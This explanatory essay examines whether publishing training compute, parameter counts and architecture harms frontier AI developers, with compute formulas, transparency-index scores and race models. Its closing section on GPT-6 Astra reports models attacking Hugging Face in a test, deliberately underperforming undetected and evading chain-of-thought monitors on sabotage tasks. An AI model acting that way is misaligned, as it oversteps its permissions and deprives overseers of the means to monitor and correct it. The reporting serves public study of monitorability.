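# Does disclosing training compute and architecture create real security or competitive risk for frontier AI models?

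## What developers publish and what they withhold

Training a large AI model means running a vast number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, usually for weeks or months. The developer knows how many operations the training took, how big the model is and how its parts fit together. In 2020, leading laboratories normally published these details in research papers. Most of the companies behind the strongest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now withhold them, arguing that competitors and attackers could use them. Many researchers want developers to publish them again. The details in dispute differ considerably in how much they reveal.

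### The quantities

A language model is a very large mathematical function that predicts text. Training adjusts the numbers inside it, called parameters. The number of parameters is the model's size, and their trained values are its weights. Anyone with the weights can run the model, and developers of open-weight models let anyone download them. Publishing a parameter count reveals far less, because readers learn the model's size but none of its weights.

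Training tokens are the pieces of text or other data that a model processes during training. A token is often a word or part of a word. The count includes repeats, so a developer that trains a model twice on the same one trillion tokens has used two trillion.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications (FLOP/s is a speed). People usually count only the final training run, which leaves out experiments and failed attempts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) published cost breakdowns from two companies. IBM reported spending $10 million on its Granite 3 8B model, of which $2 million went to the final pre-training run. Writer, a company that sells models to businesses, reported spending $7–8 million, with about $6 million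 on compute and around $1.5 million on research and development. A figure for the final run would cover a fifth of the spending at IBM and roughly four fifths at Writer.

A model's architecture is the design of its network: the number and width of its layers, how attention works (the mechanism that relates each token to the others), and how the parts connect. In a mixture of experts, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so the model has both a total parameter count and a smaller count of active parameters, those used for any one token. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active. The total count determines how much memory the model needs, while the active count largely determines the arithmetic per token, and therefore much of the cost of training and running the model.

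Hardware disclosure covers the type of chip, the number of chips, the duration of the training run and the company whose data centre hosted it. A developer can disclose any one of these and withhold the rest. Developers often multiply the number of chips by the duration and report the result in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour.

### Two formulas for compute

There are two standard ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the model:

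compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about 2, roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about 4 more. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, all of them active, on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying these numbers by 6 gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to OpenAI's own figure of 3.14 × 10²³. The formula leaves out some arithmetic in the attention mechanism that grows with the length of the text. It also fits pre-training, in which the model learns from a fixed body of data, better than reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones.

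The other starts from the chips:

compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data and for one another, and some fail. Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, to check one formula against the other. The run took 30.84 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which peak at about 989 trillion FLOP/s at the usual precision. At full utilisation, that would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵, so utilisation over the whole run was about 35%. The model formula, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, also gives 3.8 × 10²⁵.

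Both formulas multiply their terms, so anyone who knows all but one term can calculate the last. A developer that publishes compute and training tokens but withholds its parameter count therefore effectively reveals how many parameters are active.

### Scaling laws and the 20-to-1 ratio

Compute attracts so much attention because of scaling laws, which are empirical formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as parameters, data and compute grow. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the error follows a smooth power law across many orders of magnitude. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then asked how a developer with a fixed budget of compute should divide it between a bigger model and more data. They trained more than 400 models and fitted a curve of this form,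 where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

error ≈ E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The term with N shrinks as the model grows, and the term with D shrinks as the data grows. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, a larger N at the same budget forces a smaller D, so the lowest error comes from balancing the two. Hoffmann and colleagues found that N and D should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that was four times as large and used about the same compute. By the same standard, GPT-3 was much too big for its data, with fewer than two tokens per parameter.

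If a developer kept to the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, publishing compute alone would reveal its model's size, because compute would be ≈ 120 × N², where N is the number of parameters. In practice, developers depart from this ratio. Meta used about 39 tokens per parameter for Llama 3.1 405B and well over 1,000 for the 8-billion-parameter version, since a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The ratio therefore gives only a first guess at a closed model's size.

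### From research papers to system cards

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), from OpenAI, reported GPT-3's parameter count, number of layers, training tokens and training compute. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's size, training compute, architecture, hardware and training method. The company cited competition and safety as its reasons.

In *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) followed OpenAI's documentation through the later models. They found it spread across model pages, release notes, and system cards that focus on safety and deployment, and they conclude that OpenAI shared less research detail as its models came into wider use. They also point out that a single parameter count would not describe GPT-5, because OpenAI presents it as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between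 them.

Other developers have also become less open. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations for several of their most resource-intensive recent models. Developers released 80 of 2025's 95 notable models without training code. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI warns that this probably understates real growth because the companies with the largest models have stopped reporting their counts. Meta had described Llama 3 at length but issued no technical report for Llama 4, as the Transparency Index team noted in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Google published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers took up the matter.

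### The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best company-by-company comparison is the index that Wan and colleagues at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compiled in 2025. They contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 one-point indicators, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the team assembled the other six from public documents with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company could then contest its score. The average was 40.69 out of 100.

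Nine of the indicators concern compute: the compute used in the final run, the total including experiments, the duration, the type and amount of hardware, the provider, energy use, carbon emissions, water use, and how the company divides compute among its internal teams. Four more concern the model itself: its basic properties, such as size and general architecture; a detailed description of its architecture; the other models it derives from; and the compute and time it needs to do a set task. The scores on these two groups were as follows.

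| Company | Flagship model | Weights | Compute | Model information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | open | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | closed | 100% | 75% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | open | 44% | 75% |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | open | 22% | 75% |
| Meta | Llama 4 | open | 22% | 75% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | open | 11% | 75% |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | closed | 11% | 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | closed | 11% | 0% |
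| xAI | Grok 3 | closed | 11% | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | closed | 0% | 25% |
| OpenAI | o3 | closed | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | closed | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | closed | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | | 26% | 38% |

Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute their final training runs used. DeepSeek came third because it published the duration, hardware, provider and internal allocation. Nine of the 13 companies named their provider, the only compute indicator that more than half of them met, but seven of the nine simply said that they used their own cluster, which reveals little. For Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI, it was the only compute indicator they met. Eight of the 13 published nothing about compute except, at most, whose machines they used. Wan and colleagues add that companies were most secretive about the models that outside estimates suggest used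 the most compute.

The developers that disclose their architecture are almost exactly those that release their weights. Five companies described their architecture in detail, and judging by the scores, these were the five with open weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect much of its design anyway. Among the closed developers, only Writer met the standard for basic properties. Anthropic earned its single point for explaining what its model derives from.

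The zeros for OpenAI and Anthropic reflect decisions to withhold information. OpenAI wrote its own report and still scored nothing on either group. Anthropic did not write one, but it engaged with the team afterwards and said the information for 27 indicators was proprietary. The zeros for Mistral and Midjourney are weaker evidence of withholding, since the team compiled both reports from public documents. A company that writes its own report can include facts it has never published before, and on 59% of the indicators about resources, only companies that wrote their own reports scored at all.

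The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40.69 in 2025, but the team rewrote the test for 2025. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same. The share of contacted companies that submitted reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website. Seven of the nine companies with scores in both years scored lower in 2025, which suggests a real decline, though its size is uncertain because the test changed.

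Specific figures that developers stopped publishing are firmer evidence. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP and 1.2 trillion training tokens for its flagship model, but in 2025 it gave neither number for the successor. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider in 2024 and named no provider in 2025. Meta went from reporting "16000 NVIDIA A100s" to reporting 7.38 million GPU-hours on H100s, which Wan and colleagues count as a regression because Meta no longer gave the number of chips. But the newer figure is more useful to an outsider estimating compute, because the chip formula needs GPU-hours, and a chip count doesn't provide them without a training duration. A lost point on the index therefore does not always mean less information.

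The 2025 edition was still the latest in mid-October 2026, when the Brazilian magazine Exame covered it as current in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The 2025 scores describe the flagship models of spring 2025, and individual companies may have changed their practices since.

### Who receives a figure, and what it adds

The index counts only what the public can read, but a developer can also disclose information to a regulator or, under contract, to a business customer. Anything a company publishes reaches rivals, attackers, researchers and journalists at once, and the company cannot take it back. A regulator can receive the same information in confidence, as some laws now require. Business customers also have reasons to ask for it, because a firm that builds a model into its product takes on some of the model's risks.

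Wan and colleagues suggest that pressure from such customers explains why the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points on resources as the rest. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Amazon is one of the four and earned only one compute point and none on model information. Another company refused to take part because it thought this type of transparency inappropriate for enterprise-focused firms. A zero in the table therefore means that the public does not know a figure, though others may.

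Whether publication does harm depends on its marginal risk, which is the harm a disclosure adds beyond what people could do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to the release of weights, and it also applies to compute and architecture. If a rival can already estimate a model's training compute to within a factor of two, publishing the exact number only removes that remaining uncertainty. What people can already do depends on what else is public. A token count may be harmless by itself but may reveal the model's size to someone who also has the compute figure. It also depends on the recipient, since a well-funded competitor can draw on its own training runs and so starts from a much better guess than an amateur does.

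## The case for withholding the figures

Most developers that withhold compute and architecture give little explanation beyond saying that the information would help competitors or attackers. Google gives a longer explanation in its answers about Gemini 2.5, which appear in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, one of the company reports behind the 2025 index.

### Google's argument

The index team asked Google how much compute the final training run had used. Google replied that it endorsed the measuring method of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that also includes Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, but that it would not publish a number. Its reasons make up an argument in five steps:

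1. A FLOP figure and a parameter count together "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach".
2. The index also asks for the architecture and a summary of the training data. People who combined all of these could "triangulate even more specifics of our approach", which means using several known facts to infer one that Google has withheld.
3. Google would lose trade secrets as a result.
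4. The same details would make it easier to reverse-engineer the model, or work out from the outside how Google built it, and this could expose security vulnerabilities.
5. These risks outweigh the benefit of publishing the numbers.

Google objects to disclosing a compute figure in combination with other details about a model. It does not claim that the figure would do harm on its own. But a developer cannot be sure that the other details will stay private. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, employees talk to journalists, and outsiders measure how fast a model runs. A company that expects such details to come out has a reason to withhold its compute figure.

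Trade secret law gives some support to the third step. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect. Publishing a figure permanently ends its trade secret protection, while a company that withholds it can still publish it later. Even a small chance that the figure is valuable therefore favours waiting, unless publishing would benefit the company.

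The fourth step is the least developed. Google doesn't describe an attack that would become easier if the attacker knew how many FLOPs went into Gemini 2.5. It is more specific about training data, where it warns of data poisoning, in which an attacker who knows which sources a developer uses plants harmful material in them. That mechanism is clear and has no obvious counterpart for compute, where the security risk depends on triangulation and then reverse engineering both succeeding.

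Google supported the fifth step when it was asked for the total compute, including experiments. It called this figure "an increasingly flawed proxy" for a model's capabilities or risks, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute. If Google is right, the public would learn less from the figure than the people asking for it suppose.

Google gave different reasons, or none, for withholding other items. It withheld the cost of the model because the figure could reveal its research investments and product plans to competitors. It gave no reason for withholding the duration of the run or the size of the dataset. It did disclose that Gemini 2.5 Pro is a mixture of experts, trained on Google's own TPUv5p chips in groups of 8,960 spread over several data centres, but not the number of groups or parameters. This is roughly what one would expect from its argument, since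 it described the design in general terms and withheld the numbers an outsider would need for a calculation.

### How triangulation works

The arithmetic behind the second step is simple. Rearranging the formula for compute gives the number of training tokens:

tokens ≈ compute ÷ (6 × active parameters)

Suppose a developer announces that it used 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model with 200 billion active parameters. Dividing the compute by six times the parameter count gives about 83 trillion training tokens. That is about 420 tokens per parameter, 21 times the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues found to be best for a fixed budget of training compute.

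With the same 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer that kept to 20 tokens per parameter would have trained a model of about 910 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. The developer in the example trained a model less than a quarter of that size on more than four times as much data. The smaller model needs less than a quarter of the arithmetic to run, so a competitor could infer that the developer had accepted a somewhat higher error to get a model that is cheaper to serve to many customers. The competitor could also estimate what each answer costs the developer and compare this with the price to get an idea of the profit margin. It would also know that the developer had found, generated or repeated enough data to train on 83 trillion tokens, more than five times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

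This calculation is imprecise, however, because the index requires only one significant figure. A reported 10²⁶ FLOP could mean anything from 0.95 to 1.5 × 10²⁶, and 200 billion parameters could mean 150 to 250 billion, so the true ratio could be between about 250 and 1,100 tokens per parameter. The range is this wide because the calculation divides by the parameter count twice, once to find the number of tokens and once to find the ratio.

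Reinforcement learning adds more uncertainty because the index asks for compute across all stages of training, not only pre-training. If the developer in the example had used half its compute for reinforcement learning, it would have pre-trained on about 42 trillion tokens, and the ratio would be about 210. The comparison with 20 is also only approximate for a mixture of experts, because Hoffmann and colleagues derived that ratio from models in which every parameter is active.

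Google is right, then, that a competitor can work out some numbers from a few others, but these show only how large the developer made each ingredient. A competitor that knows the ratio between the ingredients still has to find out which text the developer used, how it filtered that text, and how it kept the training run stable. Knowing the ratio could save some work, though, because finding a good one takes many trial runs, and a competitor that knew what a successful developer had chosen could test fewer alternatives. How much work this would save depends on what the competitor has already learned from its own runs.

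### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI gave its reasons for withholding the figures in a single sentence of its March 2023 GPT-4 report, naming competition first and safety second. It added that it planned to share further technical details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of transparency.

OpenAI also published research on scaling without the underlying figures. It had predicted GPT-4's final error from smaller models that used at most one ten-thousandth as much compute. The report's chart of this result shows each model's compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see how accurate the prediction was without learning how much compute any model used.

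Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, explained the decision to *The Verge* the same month. He said that almost everyone at OpenAI had worked for a long time to build GPT-4, and that many other companies wanted to build the same thing. He considered competition a more pressing reason than safety at that point, but he expected safety to become more pressing as models became more powerful and easier to use for serious harm. He also said "we were wrong" about OpenAI's earlier openness.

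Sutskever was talking about sharing AI research in general, including the release of whole models. His safety argument applies more directly to releasing weights than to disclosing a parameter count. Someone who wanted to do harm with the figure would first have to train a comparable model, which Sutskever himself says takes a large organisation a long time.

The argument can be repaired by noting that some of the organisations able to train such a model may be careless or hostile, such as a company that skips safety testing or a laboratory working for an unfriendly government. If publishing the figures helped such an organisation catch up, the competitive harm would also be a safety harm. But the safety reason for withholding the figures would then depend entirely on the competitive one, because figures that don't help well-funded rivals won't help the dangerous ones among them.

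OpenAI did not repeat these reasons for the 2025 index. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers o3, it answered all nine questions about compute with "Not disclosed". Its 2023 statements may still describe its thinking, but they concerned an earlier model that had far fewer close competitors.

### Anthropic and algorithmic secrets

In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic almost always gave the same reason for withholding information, which was that the information was proprietary and was withheld "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". It gave this reason for training compute, duration, hardware, energy, carbon emissions, water, cost and architecture, which are among the 27 indicators it called proprietary.

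Anthropic said that publishing its organisation chart could put employees who work on sensitive parts of the model at risk, but it did not claim that publishing its compute or architecture would create a security risk. On licensed data, it said disclosure would not necessarily make development more responsible, which is similar to Google's doubt about the benefits.

The standard answer covers so many different things that it is hard to tell how strongly Anthropic feels about any one of them. A figure for water consumption would be useful to a competitor only as a clue to how much compute the run used. A detailed description of the architecture would be more useful, because a company must publish enough for an outsider to implement the model in full to earn the index's point for it.

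Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been more specific about what the company wants to protect. At the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, he said in March 2025 that some algorithmic secrets worth $100 million are a few lines of code, and that he was sure people were trying to steal them. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from January 2025, he called such discoveries compute multipliers. With a multiplier of 2, a developer can reach the same performance with half the compute. Amodei wrote that leading companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and occasionally about 10. Four independent multipliers of 1.2 would together roughly halve the compute a developer needs.

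Amodei's claims are about methods. A compute figure doesn't disclose a developer's methods, but it could reveal that the developer has better ones. Anyone can measure how well a released model performs, and a competitor that also knew its training compute could compare the developer's efficiency with its own. Suppose two models perform equally well, but one developer used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the other used 9 × 10²⁵. The second developer would learn that the first had better methods or data, which cut the compute needed to a third. It wouldn't know what they were, but knowing roughly how much compute they saved would help it decide how much to spend on research and whose engineers to hire. An intelligence service could use the same comparison to choose which company to target.

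This is probably the best reason to keep a bare compute figure secret, and Google's phrase about giving competitors "an idea" of its approach is broad enough to include it. Google's remark that compute has become a poor proxy for capability strengthens this reason, because the more a model's performance depends on methods, the more a competitor can learn about those methods by comparing performance with compute.

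The case is even stronger for a detailed architecture. A competitor could copy a new attention mechanism or a better way of routing tokens between experts, unlike a FLOP total, and either might be one of Amodei's secrets. An architecture also includes plainer facts, such as the number of layers, which are closer to compute in how much they reveal. Arguments for keeping a new design secret don't automatically justify withholding the parameter count.

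### Motives that companies mention less

Outsiders have suggested other motives. David Robusto examined seven leading models from 2024 for the American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency*, he thought that companies kept technical details secret partly because disclosure could expose them to legal trouble. This motive is plausible for training data. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion. A FLOP total seems less likely to prompt a lawsuit, unless a token count derived from it became evidence of how much text a company had copied.

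Robusto also found that established companies disclosed more than start-ups. On his scale of 0 to 100, Meta's Llama 3.2 scored 88.9 and Google's Gemini 1.5 scored 62.5, against 44.7 for OpenAI's o1-preview and 19.4 for xAI's Grok-2. One of his explanations is that start-ups earn their money by selling access to models and so have more to lose, while Meta and Google have other businesses. He warns that seven models are too few to be sure of this pattern. The 2025 index fits this explanation badly, because Writer, which sells access to closed models, disclosed far more about compute than Google did.

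Developers also have a commercial reason not to publish their figures alone, because they would give their rivals information and get none back. This applies even to a company that would be happy for everyone to publish, so its silence may be a poor guide to how harmful it thinks publication by the whole industry would be.

### Information and races

Another argument for secrecy is that if several developers are racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology, knowing how close their rivals are might lead all of them to take more risks. This argument does not depend on any company's commercial interests, and neither Google nor Anthropic used it to explain why they withhold compute figures.

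*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this idea mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest performance wins. The probability that the winner's AI works safely equals the level of safety that team chose. If it doesn't work safely, there is a disaster that affects everyone.

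In Armstrong and colleagues' model, building a safe AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team that loses to a safe rival gets something in between, depending on the teams' enmity, which is how much they dislike each other's victory. At full enmity, losing is as bad as a disaster. Any team that cuts safety becomes more likely to win, but its victory becomes more likely to end in disaster.

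They compared three situations that differ in what the teams know. The table gives the solutions for two teams with full enmity. Its last column gives the average chance of disaster when μ is 3. Safety is at most 1.

| What each team knows | The winner's level of safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | μ ÷ 2 | 0% |
| Only its own capability | half its own capability | 15% |
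| Both capabilities | its lead over the other team | 30% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that knows no team's capability, including its own, expects the random draw of capabilities to settle the race, so it gains little by cutting safety. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have a chance of winning. When both teams know both capabilities, a close race is very dangerous, because each keeps cutting safety to get ahead of the other. A winner ahead by only 0.1 in capability ends up with safety of 0.1 and a 90% chance of disaster. Danger also rises with more teams and more enmity, but Armstrong and colleagues described the effect of information as the surprising one.

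The result depends on the assumption that the team with the best performance always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped this assumption. They modelled two states that race to build a dangerous military technology, with advanced AI as one of their examples, and they let luck play a part. If the states' performance levels are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with this probability:

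exp(m × k₁) ÷ [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

The number m sets how much a lead affects who wins the race. When m is 0, each state has an even chance whatever it does. When m is 1, a state that leads by 0.5 wins about 62% of the time, and when m is 10, it wins more than 99% of the time. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the earlier model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that information about rivals has two opposite effects. Two states that discover they are close may cut safety to win. If they discover they are far apart, they may compete less, because the leader is comfortable and the other state has little hope of catching up. The first effect is larger only in very decisive races. In all others, the average risk is lower when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own.

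They also cite a case in which ignorance of a rival's progress made a race worse. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped drive the American project, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, since everyone then understands how effort turns into results. Scaling laws suggest that AI at least partly fits this description. But several companies sell competing models, and a company that falls behind with one model can recover with the next. This looks more like a race of low decisiveness, or a series of races without a final winner. People who expect the first sufficiently powerful system to give its developer a lasting lead will find the argument for secrecy more convincing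 than people who expect the present pattern to continue.

Even a decisive race would not necessarily mean that developers should hide how much compute they used. The teams in both race models learn about each other's capabilities, and AI developers already advertise theirs. Google withheld the training compute for Gemini 2.5 but listed the model's scores on more than a dozen tests in the same report. Rivals can also judge the model by using it. If they knew the training compute as well, they would learn something about the resources behind the model, but only for a run that had already finished. The size of a company's chip fleet and its plans for the next run would be much closer to capability as the race models define it.

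Secrecy may also make it harder for developers to slow down together. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies that advance a technology while the danger of a shared disaster grows. When this danger is high compared with profits, each company would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the companies cannot observe each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition in which each holds out, hoping the others will stop first. Publishing training compute months after a release would do little to solve this problem, because the companies would need to know whether their rivals were still training.

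## The case for publishing the figures

Advocates of publication argue that outsiders need the figures to understand why AI is improving, predict what comes next and check whether developers follow the law. Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu (2023) made this argument in *Please Report Your Compute*, an article in a magazine for computer scientists. They estimated that the Perceptron, a neural network from 1958, took about 7 × 10⁵ FLOP to train and that GPT-4 took up to 3 × 10²⁵, almost 20 orders of magnitude more. Training compute doubled about every 20 months in the early decades of machine learning and about every six months once deep learning arrived. Yet none of the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at three major AI conferences in 2021 stated its compute in an unambiguous unit such as FLOP.

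Sevilla and colleagues attribute this to a lack of norms and measuring tools. They explain what the figures are useful for but don't discuss whether publishing them could help a competitor or an attacker, so they don't answer Google's objections.

### Scale, methods and forecasts

A better model can come from more compute, better methods or both. Suppose a new model performs as well as the previous one would have with 20 times the compute. If the developer used 10 times as much compute, better methods and data account for the remaining factor of 2. If it used only twice as much, they account for a factor of 10. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart from test scores alone; they also need to know the compute. *Please Report Your Compute*, Epoch AI's summary of its article, lists this use of compute figures first. The distinction also matters outside research, because only a few companies can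 afford much larger training runs, while many may soon be able to use a better method.

A rival would make the same comparison to find out whether a competitor has better methods. The public benefit and the commercial harm therefore come from the same calculation, and a developer cannot publish a number for researchers without also giving it to rivals.

Published figures would also improve forecasts. With enough pairs of compute and performance, researchers can fit a curve and extend it to larger runs, which Sevilla and colleagues hoped would give early warning of new capabilities and risks. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, examines how well this works. Across 231 language models, larger runs clearly went with lower error at predicting the next token. Compute correlates less strongly with performance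 averaged over many tasks, and it does not reliably predict performance on any single task. A forecaster could expect the next large model to be better in general without knowing whether it could, for example, find security flaws.

Sevilla and colleagues asked developers to report the total FLOP of the final training run, and said that hardware and training time alone were not an acceptable substitute. A reader who knows only the hardware and training time still has to guess the utilisation. They also recommended that developers state the number format, because a chip's peak speed is higher for less precise arithmetic.

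### Legal thresholds, energy and cost

In 2023 Sevilla and colleagues suggested that rules could apply to models above a certain amount of compute. The EU's AI Act now places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers notify the Commission rather than the public, so the law can work without publication. Publication would add a check by people outside the regulator.

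Erben and colleagues propose two ways to check a declared compute figure. Developers would calculate it once from the hardware they used and once from the model's size and token count, and a large difference between the results would point to an error or a false report. The regulator would also look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. If developers published just the total, journalists and researchers could run only the second check. For the first, they would also need the hardware details, model size and token count, the combination that Google least wants to publish.

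Secrecy has also made the rules harder to write. Erben and colleagues, whom the Commission's own research service had engaged to advise on the threshold, based much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies. They wrote that, of the companies that had recently released reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. This is good evidence that secrecy harms the public interest, although confidential reporting could remove much of that harm.

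Published compute figures also help outsiders estimate energy use. Ten of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed none of the key environmental facts. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that its flagship model took 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP and 570,000–760,000 kilowatt-hours to train, but Wan and colleagues found that it gave no energy figure in 2025. The 2024 figures work out to roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP per kilowatt-hour, so someone who knew only the compute of a similar run could make a fair guess at its electricity use. Carbon emissions are much harder to estimate, because they depend at least as much on the source of the electricity as on the FLOP total. AI21 Labs put its emissions at anywhere from 2 to 300 tonnes, a range too wide to be explained by the uncertainty in its electricity use.

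Compute figures would also show what it costs to compete. *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), from the Latin American news site Infobae, puts the cost of training OpenAI's newest flagship model at $500 million to $1 billion. The estimate assumes 100,000 chips running for 90 to 120 days at $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour. Infobae does not say who made it. If OpenAI published its GPU-hours, only the price per chip-hour would remain uncertain.

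Even then, outsiders wouldn't know how much the whole project cost. Applying the shares from IBM (a fifth) and Writer (about four fifths) to Infobae's estimate would put Astra's total between about $600 million and $5 billion. The total compute, including experiments, would therefore be a better guide than the final run to whether a new company could afford to enter the market.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, concludes that more transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust. Disclosure can hurt one company's competitive position without harming the public. A company that loses its lead because it published a useful figure suffers a real loss, but its customers may gain from having more suppliers.

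However, Bommasani and colleagues do not make compute a priority. In their main principles, they call for more transparency about data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before release and effects after release. Someone could accept all of this and still think a FLOP total matters little.

### The design of GPT-6 Astra

A dispute about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed that an architectural choice can affect public safety. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* first reported that a technique in the forthcoming model would make it and similar models reveal less of their "thinking". *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …* (Kahn, 2026) described the technique as a looped transformer, which OpenAI had used for part of the model.

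In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, each token passes through every layer once before the model writes the next token. Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps in a chain of thought, which people and monitoring software can read. In a looped transformer, the data go through some layers several times before the model writes the next token. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its second and third layers three times, so the data go through eight layers of processing between one written token and the next. The extra processing takes the form of long lists of numbers, which researchers are only beginning to learn to read.

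Developers use chains of thought to notice when a model does something it shouldn't. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank in Washington, told Kahn that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators had been able to work out what happened.

OpenAI was fairly open about how Astra behaved. Its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no evidence that the model hid its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.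 According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the successor model's system card, OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

OpenAI said much less about how it had built the model. The safety overview does not mention architecture. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about 28 pages on monitorability and about one on the model's data and training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded on social media to The Information's report. He and several colleagues said that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, and he promised more details of the architecture later.

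Pachocki also partly disclosed the depth of Astra's computation, saying it was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, so *The Specter Of Neuralese* had to guess that GPT-4 might have 120 and that Astra's computation might be equivalent to 180 layers.

It isn't clear that looping made Astra harder to monitor. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) still treated the architecture as rumour six days after the model's release. According to Sify, a technology site, Raschka considered the connection much weaker than some headlines suggested. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing how much processing Astra and earlier models do between written tokens, which a parameter count or FLOP total would not show. Researchers could then see whether monitorability fell as that processing increased, although a few models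 would not prove the cause.

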